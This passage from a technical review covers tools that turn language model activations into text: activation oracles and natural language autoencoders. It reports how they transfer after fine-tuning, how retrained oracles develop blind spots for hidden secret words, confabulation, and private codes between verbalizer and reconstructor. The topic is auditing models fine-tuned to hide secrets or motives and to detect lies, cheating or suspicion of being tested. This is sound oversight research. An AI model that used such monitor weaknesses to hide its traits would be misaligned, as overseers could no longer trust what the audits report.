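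The 70B model's scores suggest why other models struggle. Its activations differ in length from the target's, so it needs a projection, a matrix that converts one to the other. Training the projection in advance to match the two models' activations nearly tripled the score on whole activations. Much of the 70B model's difficulty was therefore in translating the activations rather than describing them. A copy of the target avoids most of this work and needs fewer examples. With 0.8% of the training data, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final score on new directions, as judged by another language model, while Qwen3-8B reached 35% of its own, lower final score.

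With a better translator, the gap can almost disappear. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trains an adapter to convert one model's activations into inputs for another, first by having the explainer reproduce the original text and then by having it answer questions. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, a Llama-3.1-8B explainer scored 0.379 for how close its answers were in meaning to the correct ones, while Qwen3-4B scored 0.369 and the larger Qwen3-14B scored 0.388. The questions were about the content of the text, such as a person's profession, which may be easier to translate between models than details of the target's own computation.

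A smaller explainer also takes less computation to train. For a 12-billion-parameter target, using a 4-billion-parameter explainer instead of a copy of the target cut the second training stage from 26.5 to 11.6 GPU-hours per pass through the data. Each new target and layer still needs its own adapter.

### When a model predicts its own behaviour

Li and colleagues also trained explainers to predict the results of experiments on a target. In one, they replaced an activation from "Paris is the capital of" with the corresponding one from "Rome is the capital of", and the explainer had to predict whether the target's answer would change and, if so, to what. In another, the explainer had to predict how removing a hint would change the target's answer to a multiple-choice question. The table gives the percentage of predictions that were completely correct.

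| Experiment | Target | Same model explains | Other model explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced activation | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 |
| Replaced activation | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 41.7 |
| Removed hint | Qwen3-8B | 62.7 | 14.6 |
| Removed hint | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.2 | 33.1 |

Self-explanation worked better in three of the four cases. In the fourth, Qwen predicted Llama's answers better than Llama itself did. Llama was a poor explainer on this task, and training lowered its share of completely correct predictions from 21.0% to 18.2%. A copy of the target has an advantage, but a more capable model can still explain the target better.

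The advantage doesn't come entirely from reading activations. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen to explain itself without giving it the replacement activation, its score fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, still above Llama's 54.1% with the activation. A copy of the target can predict many of the target's answers because it would give the same answers itself, so a correct prediction is weak evidence that an explainer has read anything from the activation.

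*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) deliberately uses this advantage. It trains Qwen3.6-27B to play an additional role, the observer, which answers questions about what the model has done or would do in a conversation. The observer processes the whole conversation with the same weights as the model it describes, so nobody has to choose which activations to insert. In tests that included detecting flattery, lies and cheating on programming tasks, its mean AUC was 0.907, compared with 0.796 for an activation oracle (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The observer also had access to the conversation itself, so the comparison doesn't show that it reads activations better.

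Two larger models trained on the same data about Qwen scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that sharing the target's weights matters, though these low scores probably exaggerate the benefit of self-explanation. An external model that read the conversations without this training scored 0.828, so the two larger models may have been poor monitors to begin with, or the training may have made them worse.

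## When the described model is fine-tuned or the describer is retrained

Developers fine-tune their language models often, and each time they must decide whether to keep the explainer they trained on the old version or retrain it. Keeping it saves computation, but the explainer was trained only on the old version's activations. Retraining removes that mismatch but also changes the explainer, so if a description differs from before, either model could be the reason. In the experiments so far, old explainers still worked well after light fine-tuning, while retraining sometimes left an explainer unable to detect what the fine-tuning had added.

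### Using the old explainer on a fine-tuned model

The secret-keeping tests by Karvonen and colleagues all tested transfer, since the oracles had never received activations from a fine-tuned model. For the secret-word and gender models, 90% of the fine-tuning data was ordinary chat, because narrow fine-tuning can leave a trace that is unusually easy to read. The oracles could evidently find new information in a fine-tuned model, but these tests can't show how much accuracy an oracle loses, because the original model has no secret to compare with.

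Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs also transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, though they say they did not study this carefully. When they investigated the altered version of Claude Haiku 3.5, they initialized the NLA from the altered model.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* measures the transfer directly. The researchers took the released NLAs for four open models and ran them unchanged on 20 fine-tuned versions of each model, each hiding a different secret word. They compared the FVE, the share of variance that the reconstruction explains, before and after fine-tuning. They also measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations:

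shift = (squared distance between the new and old activations for the same token) / (variance of the original model's activations).

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 is comparable to the usual spread between neutral prompts.

| Target | Median shift, neutral prompts | Median shift, prompts about the secret | Change in FVE, neutral prompts | Change in FVE, prompts about the secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
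| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.088 | 0.300 | +0.091 | +0.101 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.097 | 0.263 | +0.045 | −0.019 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.101 | 0.516 | +0.048 | −0.045 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.177 | 0.720 | −0.075 | −0.309 |

Only the NLA for Llama lost much FVE, and because it started higher, it still did about as well as the NLA for Qwen did on the original Qwen model. Llama's activations shifted the most, but its NLA also lost more FVE per unit of shift than the others. Prompts about the secret shifted the activations about three to five times as far as neutral prompts, so a developer who checks an old NLA only on ordinary text will overestimate how well it still works.

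An NLA can get a high FVE on a fine-tuned model even if its text describes only the original model. Suppose an NLA reconstructed the original model's activations perfectly but none of the changes from fine-tuning. Its FVE on the new activations would be 1 minus the shift, or about 0.91 for Qwen on neutral prompts and 0.70 on prompts about the secret. Real NLAs usually score between 0.6 and 0.8, so neither score would be unusually low.

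### Does the text mention the change?

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran the same released verbalizers on versions of the four models fine-tuned to hide "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions named the model's own secret at 14% to 27% of token positions.

The control makes this result convincing. All three versions of a model received identical prompts, which contained none of the three words. At the positions in this shared text, the descriptions named the model's own secret 12% to 25% of the time and another version's secret at most 2.8% of the time. Because the text was the same, the difference must have come from the activations, so the verbalizers responded to a change they had never encountered in training.

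An explainer can also take as input the difference between two versions' activations for the same token, which removes much of what the versions have in common. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* applies NLAs to such differences in models that hide a secret word, using only neutral prompts. The secret word appeared in the explanations most often at positions before the user's message, where the activations are the same whatever the user writes. An auditor can therefore look for a change before the model has generated anything. However, the NLAs often mentioned "book", and to a lesser extent "song", for models hiding other words, so the appearance of either is weak evidence that it is the secret word.

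Broader changes were harder to describe. One test used three versions of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and extreme sports. An AI agent read each method's output and tried to work out what the fine-tuning had done, and its answer was graded from 1 to 5. Activation oracles averaged 3.18 and NLAs 2.67, compared with 1.80 for an agent that could only chat with the original and fine-tuned models. A combination of existing tools that needs no training scored highest, at 3.55.

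The NLA's training partly explains its lower grade. Nearly all its descriptions included a genre label, usually at the start, such as "Blog-style article tone with actionable financial advice structure". Only some mentioned the subject of the fine-tuning, so the agent treated the labels as the main finding.

### Retraining from scratch is a harder test

Fine-tuning usually keeps a network's units in the same order, while retraining from scratch does not. If an explainer learned from network A that a positive first activation means a positive input, it would misinterpret network B, whose units are swapped. Similarly, training a language model from new starting weights could put the same information in different directions, which an explainer could then misinterpret.

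None of these studies tests an old explainer on the same language model retrained from scratch with a new seed. The closest test is in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, which includes Qwen2.5-Coder. That model's developers trained the Qwen2.5 base model on more than 5.5 trillion additional tokens of mostly code, then taught it to follow instructions again. The original NLA was unusable on the resulting model. In contrast, a single pass of lightweight training to make Qwen sound more human had no significant effect on the FVE. Qwen2.5-Coder still shares a starting point with the NLA's original target, so a model with entirely new starting weights would probably be at least as difficult for the NLA to explain.

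An existing explainer may still work on a changed model if the model's activations are translated first. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) trains small adapters that convert other models' activations into a form that an unchanged NLA for Qwen2.5-7B can read. It tests the resulting descriptions with a text classifier trained on descriptions of Qwen's own activations. The classifier was 95.3% accurate on Qwen, 88.2% to 94.4% on the models used as sources and 84.9% on OLMo. The similarity between original and rebuilt activations fell only from 0.866 to between 0.820 and 0.848. Translation losses were also small in *Universal Activation Verbalizer*. A developer who retrains a model from scratch might therefore need only a new adapter.

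Costarelli, Allen and Field (2024), in *Meta-Models*, report that their explainer generalises across model families. They trained the explainer, Microsoft's phi-2, on activations from the target, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. This shows that a model from one family can learn to read a model from another, but not that a trained explainer can be moved to a new target without more training.

The ability to answer a new kind of question did transfer in their experiment. After training only on questions about sentiment, phi-2 could tell with about 75% accuracy whether Llama was lying, where guessing would give 50%. Adding questions about emotions and languages to the training lowered accuracy to about 50%. Each measured accuracy is an average of only two runs.

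### An oracle that learns to miss the secret

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reports an experiment in which retraining an oracle on a fine-tuned model made it less specialized in that model.

The researchers fine-tuned 20 copies of Qwen3-8B, four for each of five secret words ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book"). For each word, two cooperative copies gave hints without saying the word, and two strict copies refused to reveal it. One copy of each type learned only from secret-word data, and the other learned from half secret-word data and half ordinary chat.

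They then trained an oracle for each copy and one for the original model. Every oracle started from the original Qwen3-8B and had the same training data and settings, so the only difference was which model supplied the activations. Had an oracle started as a copy of a secret-keeping model, it might have inherited that model's habit of avoiding the word.

For the test, the researchers collected activations from the copies' replies in five situations:

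- The user asks for a hint.
- The user tries to force the copy to reveal the word.
- The reply is a fixed neutral phrase, such as "I understand."
- The user asks the copy to think about the word without saying it.
- The user asks about something unrelated, such as arithmetic.

Each oracle then had to answer the question "What is the secret word in this text?" The clearest results came from the cooperative copies trained only on secret-word data:

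| Oracle's training activations came from | Exact word | Exact word or close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

Training on a copy with a different secret reduced exact recovery by 23 percentage points, and training on one with the same secret reduced it by another 36. All the oracles did worse on the strict copies and differed less from one another. Even there, oracles trained on the same word had no reliable advantage.

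An oracle's blind spot depends on the word it was trained on, not on the model. The researchers fine-tuned further copies to hide both "leaf" and "moon". Oracles trained on "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and oracles trained on "moon" did the reverse.

The oracle probably learns to ignore the secret during training. An oracle trained on the "leaf" copy receives activations that nearly all carry some trace of "leaf", but its training questions are about other things, such as sentiment or the next few words, so answering "leaf" would almost always be wrong. If this is right, retraining could also make an oracle miss other traits that fine-tuning has spread throughout a model, which are often what an auditor is looking for.

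### Where the word gets lost

The word was clearly present in the copies' activations, since the oracle trained on the original model could recover it. To find out what happened to it inside the other oracles, the researchers converted their final activations into scores for every possible token and ranked the hidden word. A rank of 1 means that it was the top choice. These are the median ranks when cooperative copies gave hints:

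| Hidden word | Oracle trained on the original model | Oracles trained on other words | Oracle trained on the same word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 1 | 1 to 34 | 97 |
| Flag | 1 | 1 to 13 | 247 |
| Leaf | 3 | 15 to 367 | 8,788 |
| Moon | 1 | 1 to 29 | 267 |
| Wave | 2 | 7 to 48 | 252 |

Each oracle gave its lowest rank to the word it had been trained on. Yet a linear classifier reading the same oracles' activations was about 93% accurate at identifying which of the five words a copy was hiding, compared with 20% for guessing. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* concludes that the oracle still represents the word but does not carry it through to its answer.

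The classifier is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Its input is activations averaged over the oracle's answer, so if an oracle always answers "tree" for the "leaf" copy, the classifier can identify that copy from the word "tree". It was also about 98% accurate at the oracle's fourth layer, although the researchers inserted the copy's activations only at layer 18. At the fourth layer, it was probably relying on the words in the answers.

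A second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers switched off the oracle's adapter a few layers at a time, which removed the oracle's training from those layers only. Switching it off in layers 18 to 23 restored the hidden word's probability most consistently, while switching it off in the early or final layers did not. Because the input was the same, information about the word must still have reached layers 18 to 23, and the adapter must have kept it out of the answer. These are the first layers to process the copy's activations, so the loss starts almost as soon as the oracle receives them.

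The experiment covers one base model and five words, with one training seed, so it doesn't show how much the 35% would vary between seeds. Chance is an unlikely explanation, though, because all five words show the same pattern. Karvonen and colleagues insert activations much earlier, after the second layer, and their recipe might produce a smaller or larger blind spot.

### Training that rewards naming the secret

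Retraining can also improve an explainer, if the training rewards the right information. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, the researchers continued training two NLAs on activation differences from models hiding six words, mixed with word analogies. They added a bonus to the usual reward:

reward = −(reconstruction error) + α · m,

where m is 1 if the description contains the correct word and 0 otherwise. They then tested the NLAs on models hiding seven other words. The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B named the right secret in 35.8% of its descriptions, up from 9.2%, and seldom named another model's secret. The NLA for Gemma-3-12B improved only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

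The bonus also made the Qwen NLA use terms that suggest concealment, such as "hint" and "secret", less often. Their frequency fell by 9 percentage points on average and by 56 at the most affected position. Someone comparing the NLA's descriptions before and after this training might conclude that the described model had become less secretive, when only the explainer had changed.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA for the altered Haiku 3.5 on that model's own activations, without such a bonus. It still mentioned the model's hidden motive more often as training progressed, apart from an unexplained spike halfway through. One possible reason for the increase is that these mentions were concentrated at the start of the assistant's turn. The reconstructor can learn to add a trait that is the same in every activation even if the text omits it, but it needs the text to reconstruct a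 trait that varies between activations.

### What the first examples leave behind

Claude's guesses in the supervised stage can also shape an NLA's text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests this by changing only the guesses used in training, with Qwen2.5-7B as the target model.

In the first test, every example ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to repeat the sentence, but reinforcement learning removed it within the first 100 of about 780 steps. In the second test, Claude added expressions of love for Carthage throughout the explanations. Carthage appeared in 9% of the descriptions after 100 steps and in 2 out of 1,000 at the end, probably because descriptions have a length limit and words about Carthage take up space without helping to rebuild the activation.

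In the third test, Claude wrote deliberately false explanations. Another version of Claude then judged which of the trained NLA's claims were true of the text.

| Initial examples | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE at the end | True claims before reinforcement learning | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

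The two NLAs explained the same target and ended with almost the same FVE, but one made about ten times as many true claims as the other. Reinforcement learning removed material that didn't help reconstruction, but it did little to correct false statements. This may be because much of the useful information is in the last paragraph, which describes the final token. Claude usually quoted that token correctly even when told to write falsehoods, and an NLA trained only on last paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67.

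These NLAs were small and trained on only 20,000 documents. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 64% of themes and 24% of details, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Starting from deliberate falsehoods is also much more extreme than anything a developer would do. Even so, anyone who retrains an NLA should reuse the same initial examples, because changing them can alter the text without noticeably changing FVE.

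### Private meanings

The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they might use words with meanings that only they share. If the verbalizer wrote "cat" for every dog and "dog" for every cat, the reconstructor could learn to swap them back. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves that no such consistent relabelling changes the reconstruction score. Verbalizers from two training runs could therefore give words different meanings and write different text about the same target, with equal scores.

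One way to look for private meanings is to give a verbalizer's text to a reconstructor that was trained with a different verbalizer. The study did this with the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. A reconstructor converted a description of a conversation, one true account of it, and up to eight slightly false accounts into separate activations, then picked the account whose activation was closest to the description's. The score is 0% if the description helps no more than a description of an unrelated conversation would, and 100% if the pick is always right.

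With Qwen's descriptions, Gemma's reconstructor did no worse than Qwen's own, which scored about 18%. With Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's own reconstructor did better than Qwen's, at least when the true account kept its original wording. This suggests that Gemma's NLA has some private meanings. The Qwen result is less informative because a score of 18% leaves little room for Gemma's reconstructor to do worse.

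Private meanings also make it risky to update only half of an NLA. If a developer pairs an old verbalizer with a new reconstructor, the FVE may fall even though the text hasn't changed.

### What to do after each update

After light fine-tuning, the old explainer is the best place to start. It needs no further training, and using the same explainer for both versions of the model makes the comparison fair. The developer should check its FVE, or its accuracy on questions with known answers, using prompts related to the new training data. If the results are much worse, or if the update involved heavy further training, the explainer needs an adapter or retraining.

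A developer who retrains the explainer should keep the old one and run both explainers on both versions of the model. Suppose a bank fine-tunes its chat assistant on sales calls, and the assistant starts steering customers towards a savings account. The table gives the share of descriptions that mention savings accounts.

| Invented data | Old assistant | Fine-tuned assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Old explainer | 1% | 30% |
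| Retrained explainer | 1% | 3% |

If the bank replaced the assistant and the explainer together, it would compare 1% with 3% and see almost no change. The top row keeps the explainer fixed and shows a large change. The right-hand column shows that the two explainers disagree about the same assistant. Either the retrained explainer has a blind spot, or the old one is confabulating because the activations differ from those it was trained on. The bank should read a sample of the assistant's replies before trusting either explainer.

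*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) found that asking oracles to state their confidence produced useless figures. If an auditor could list the possible answers in advance, having the oracle score each one worked best. Otherwise, the best guide was how often twenty sampled answers agreed. But agreement may not reveal a blind spot, because the retrained oracles in the hidden-word experiment were often confident in the wrong word.

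Training the new explainer on activations from both versions of the model might prevent the blind spot, because some examples would then lack the new trait. This is untested. To test it, the bank could fine-tune a copy of the assistant to hide a known word, train an explainer on activations from both the copy and the old assistant, and check whether the explainer finds the word. Planting the word after training the explainer would be easier but wouldn't test for the blind spot, which comes from training on activations that already contain the word.

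## Checking that an explanation comes from the target network

An explanation may stay the same after retraining because the network's function stayed the same, or because the explainer never based its answer on the network. The second case is easy to detect when the explainer writes "absolute value of x" for everything. It is harder to detect when a language model writes fluent text about any activation, because the text varies with the input and often sounds right. Five checks, roughly in order of how much work they take, can separate the two cases.

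| Check | What it rules out | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the explanation with a constant answer on realistic inputs | A high score that only reflects how common one answer is | The constant scores as well |
| Give the explainer random or mismatched weights or activations | An explainer that ignores what it receives | The explanation hardly changes |
| Give a similar model only the target's input text | An answer that anyone could get without looking inside the target | The text-only model does as well |
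| Plant a known change in the target | An explainer that answers from its own knowledge | It misses the change, or reports it for a model that lacks it |
| Score the explanation with a second, independently trained reader | Private meanings shared by two models that trained together | False claims matter to the first reader but not to the second |

### Beating a constant

The I-Net's tree for the cervical cancer network failed the first check because it matched the network on 84.7% of patients, the same share as giving the same answer for every patient. For an NLA, the FVE already accounts for this baseline, because always guessing the average activation scores 0.

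For yes-or-no questions, a tester should compute both accuracy and AUC. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question is. On a test for flattery, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, which is chance. But when they ranked the cases by how strongly the oracle favoured "Yes" over "No", the AUC was 0.83, so the oracle had picked up a real signal and only its cut-off was wrong.

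For free text, the baseline is how often the explainer makes a claim where it shouldn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They flagged a transcript if any of 50 descriptions mentioned a test. This method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts (4%), both of which were conversations about designing tests. By comparison, it flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 actual evaluations.

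### Swapping the network or its activations

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues made the second check a standard test for attributions in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced an image classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and recomputed the maps of important pixels. Randomising the weights destroys what the classifier learned, so the maps should change. Gradient maps did, but maps from guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network, mostly traced edges in the picture and stayed much the same until the randomisation reached the early layers.

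Later work made the test less decisive. Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that some of the results came from the choice of tasks rather than from the attribution methods. When the image is a digit on a blank background, for instance, any map has little to highlight except the digit. In 2023, Binder and colleagues showed that maps of pure noise pass easily because they change each time they are generated. They also showed that channels with large activations tend to keep a strong influence after the layers above them are randomised, so even a good map may change only partly. The test can detect an explainer that ignores the network, but passing it doesn't show that the explanation is right.

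With a text explainer, the tester can swap in an activation from a different text, but the choice of text affects the result. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) first paired each activation with the next one in the dataset, and a control that should have scored at chance scored 0.163. Neighbouring entries often came from the same document and shared the same facts. Pairing entries half a dataset apart brought the score back to chance.

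An unrelated text is also too easy a comparison, because an explanation can pass by getting the topic right. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, therefore used 658 pairs of similar texts with different answers to one question. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", for example, give opposite answers to "Who lent the book?" A judge model received only an NLA's explanation and the question. The score was

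log [ p(correct answer | matching explanation) / p(correct answer | explanation of the other text) ].

An explanation that mentions only that a book was lent scores zero. Across three target models, the score rose from 0.6–1.1 after the supervised stage to 1.2–2.4 within a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

The parts of the score are easier to interpret as the probability the judge assigned to the correct answer. Without an explanation, this probability was 50%. With the matching explanation, its geometric mean rose during training from 60–67% to 68–82%. With the other text's explanation, it fell from 22–32% to 8–20%. Most of the score's improvement therefore came from wrong explanations misleading the judge more, but both changes show that the explanations contained details of the particular activation.

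### Comparing with the input alone

An explainer can depend on the activation and still reveal nothing about what the target did with its input. Karvonen and colleagues train oracles largely by having them predict the text just before or after an activation, so an oracle becomes good at recovering nearby words. It is also a capable language model, so it can answer questions about those words itself. For example, it could recover the earlier message to the bank's assistant, "I lost my job in March and wanted to ask about my loan", and answer questions about the customer from the text alone.

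1. The oracle receives the activation at "loan" and recovers something like "lost my job" from it.
2. The bank asks whether the customer is likely to have trouble repaying.
3. The oracle reasons from the recovered words and answers "Yes".

The answer is sensible, but it would be the same whether or not the assistant had drawn that conclusion. The bank could have got it by giving the message to any language model. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls this text inversion and attributes many apparent successes to it. It also found that oracles' answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and that the oracles gave confident but made-up details when pushed to be specific.

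In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) compared the text-only baseline with two explainers, using questions from earlier evaluations of such methods, for example which currency a country uses. The explainers were a model that was trained on LatentQA's questions and reads the activations of every token, and Patchscopes, which inserts a single activation into a prompt and needs no training. The table gives the average accuracy over six kinds of question.

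| What the answering model receives | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations of all tokens, after training | 64% | 61% |
| One activation, no training | 38% | 27% |
| Only the input text | 64% | 68% |

To test whether text inversion was feasible, they then trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from its activations at layer 15. An ordinary Llama answering the questions from the rebuilt text averaged 64%, compared with 61% for the trained explainer reading the same layer. The explainer could therefore score this well by rebuilding the text internally, but we can't tell from these questions whether it does.

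NLAs seem less exposed to this problem. Their descriptions sometimes quote the input but are too short to reproduce a long one. When Dingeto gave a released NLA's reconstructor the original text instead of the description, the reconstruction score fell from 0.84 to 0.27. Part of that drop occurs because the reconstructor was trained on text in the style of the descriptions.

### Planting a change

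The text-only baseline doesn't help when a question is about something the target learned in training. To test this case, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues invented people with favourite foods, sports and so on, and fine-tuned a target on their biographies. The explainer never trained on these biographies, so it should be able to report the facts only by reading the target. In one version, the facts fitted the associations of each name; in another, the researchers shuffled the facts among the people; and in a third, the names and facts were pure fantasy.

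| Facts the target learned | Country correct, text only | Country correct, trained explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the name | 36% | 72% |
| Shuffled | 2% | 3% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% |

The explainer was guessing from the names, so the 72% doesn't show that its answers came from the target network. When it received activations from the model trained on shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones that model had learned.

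In the reverse test, the researchers trained the explainer on the fantasy facts and gave it activations from a Llama that had not been trained on them. The explainer answered 27% of questions correctly, averaged over the six attributes, compared with 24% when the target had also been trained on the facts, so the target's training made no visible difference. Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible answers.

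Explainers with broader training do better. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles recover biographical facts about invented people that a model learned in fine-tuning, even when the input doesn't contain them. But *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* reports few correct answers on this kind of test.

A planted change may also be easier to find than a natural one. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The difference in activations is enough to identify the subject, even on the first few tokens of random text. Adding that difference to a model's activations makes the model write text like the fine-tuning data. An explainer that finds a planted change might therefore miss a less concentrated change produced by ordinary training. An oracle trained on the changed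 model may also learn to ignore the change.

The reverse test would help with the audit of the altered Claude Haiku 3.5. That model's training included fictional documents about an Oxford study of 52 scoring biases, and the NLA's explanations sometimes named the study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues kept these documents out of the NLA's own training text, but they started the NLA from the altered model and acknowledge that its weights therefore implicitly contained information from them. Running the same NLA on an unaltered Haiku would show how much this matters, because any mention of the study in those explanations would have to come from the NLA.

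### Using a second reader

An NLA's two halves may come to share private meanings, which a second reader can expose. Dingeto calls these private codes and looked for them in small transformers trained on template stories, where the true content of every activation is known. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, but the NLA described "Mia at the market carrying a mirror" and still got a reconstruction score of 0.94.

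The score compares the rebuilt activation ĥ with the real one h:

r = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor),

where cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and the floor is its average for mismatched pairs. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. To find out which words the score depends on, Dingeto changed one claim at a time and measured the drop. Changing "Mia", which was true, cost only 0.01. Changing "market" cost 0.10 and changing "mirror" cost 0.11, although both were false. The reconstructor had learned to use these words as signals for something else.

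Codes of this kind appeared in all five standard training runs. Dingeto then trained a second reconstructor that had never processed the first pair's descriptions. The score depended on 53% to 89% of the claims in the coded positions with the original reconstructor, and on 8% to 23% with the independent one. True claims that had affected the score before still did, although the overall score was 0.17 to 0.38 lower. If the second reconstructor had just been worse, the true claims would have lost their effect as well.

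Rewording the description is an easier but weaker test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. This rules out codes that depend on particular phrasing or order. But "mirror" would stay "mirror" in a paraphrase and become "miroir" in French, so the test could miss a false word with a private meaning.

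### Text that identifies an activation without describing it

Dingeto found a different problem in the NLA that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released for Qwen2.5-7B. Paraphrasing the text lowered the NLA's score only from 0.84 to 0.75, but masking the content words lowered it to 0.04. The score therefore depended on the text's meaning, but mostly on its general subject. When Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims, such as names and numbers, the score fell by more than 0.05 for only 2.1% of them.

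That figure is a lower bound, because in a control the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If it missed specific claims equally often, the true share would be about 7% or 8%. The edits also have to change only the claim being tested. One editing model often rewrote the surrounding words too, which made the score seem to depend on specific claims about seven times as often as it did.

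Many of the specific facts were probably not in the activation. A linear classifier recovered them from single activations only about 6% of the time after correcting for chance, compared with 18% for the general subject. The verbalizer writes a name anyway, and the reward does little to discourage wrong names.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues more generally that reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough information to pick out the right activation. A text can do that without saying anything true about the activation, just as a library's shelf mark leads to the right book without describing its contents. The paper argues that a better test is to change the internal state and check whether the target behaves as the explanation predicts. In earlier work, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced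 the internal feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran tests of this kind. At the end of a line of verse, an NLA's description suggested that Opus 4.6 planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions to activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model changed its rhyme accordingly about half the time. In another test, the model's instructions gave a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model choose odd numbers more often.

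*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts that these edits show a causal link but does not accept that the state is a "belief" about rewards. The added vector might work like an extra line in the prompt. The paper raises a similar objection to the results on whether the model suspects it is being tested. Making a prompt more realistic reduced the signs of suspicion, but a state that only tracked how artificial the prompt looked would have changed in the same way.

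### Confabulation during training

Reconstruction rewards useful text more reliably than true text, and Lek and colleagues measured what happens to each as training continues. They retrained NLAs for three open models with the original recipe and tested them every 100 steps up to step 1,600. Separate prompts to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judged three things:

- Usefulness: given only the explanation, can the judge classify the text, choose its real continuation from ten options, and predict whether the target will answer, refuse or ask for clarification?
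- Support: given the explanation and the source text, what share of the claims does the text fail to support or contradict?
- Writing: how many unclear, inconsistent or repetitive passages does the explanation contain?

Usefulness rose during training, but so did unsupported claims and writing defects. An index combining the latter two correlated with FVE at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. For example, given a text about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, Qwen's NLA gave the "actual full name" as Kristopher Ellis and then as Tracy Ellzell.

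The four NLAs released by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the same mixture. The judge chose the correct continuation from their explanations at least 96.6% of the time, but 76% to 93% of their claims were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. Some of these claims may describe something in the activation, such as a name the model was predicting. The judge excluded explicit predictions and claims about hidden computation, but it could check the remaining claims only against the source text.

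This conflicts with the original study by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, in which the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. That study tested much larger Claude models and used a different judge, and either difference could have affected the result. However, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* also found that true claims became rarer during training on Qwen, so the rise is not unique to one study.

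Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes, which are right far more often than names or details. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. On average, deleting true claims hurts reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect is too irregular to check a single claim. The researchers also warn that a verbalizer might infer things that the activation doesn't contain, and that nobody can trace a sentence back to the part of the activation that produced it.

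### Rewarding more than the average activation

Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the reconstructor having to output a single activation when a description usually fits many. Its best guess therefore points towards their average. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be an arrow of length 1 pointing right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four, but right and left average to zero, so the smallest possible expected squared error is the same as with no description, and the verbalizer gets no reward for a true and useful statement.

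Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation,

x = a·h + b·ε, with a² + b² = 1,

where ε is random noise. The reconstructor has to separate the noise from the activation with the help of the description. If the noisy arrow lies between right and up, "horizontal" settles the matter. The reward adds up the errors over a wide range of noise levels, from almost pure noise to almost none. In the four-arrow example, the description now earns a reward of about log 2, the value of halving the possibilities.

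| Target | NLA | Classification (%) | Predicting the target's response (%) | Unsupported or contradicted claims (%) | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original recipe | 79.7 | 74.9 | 83.7 | 1.63 |
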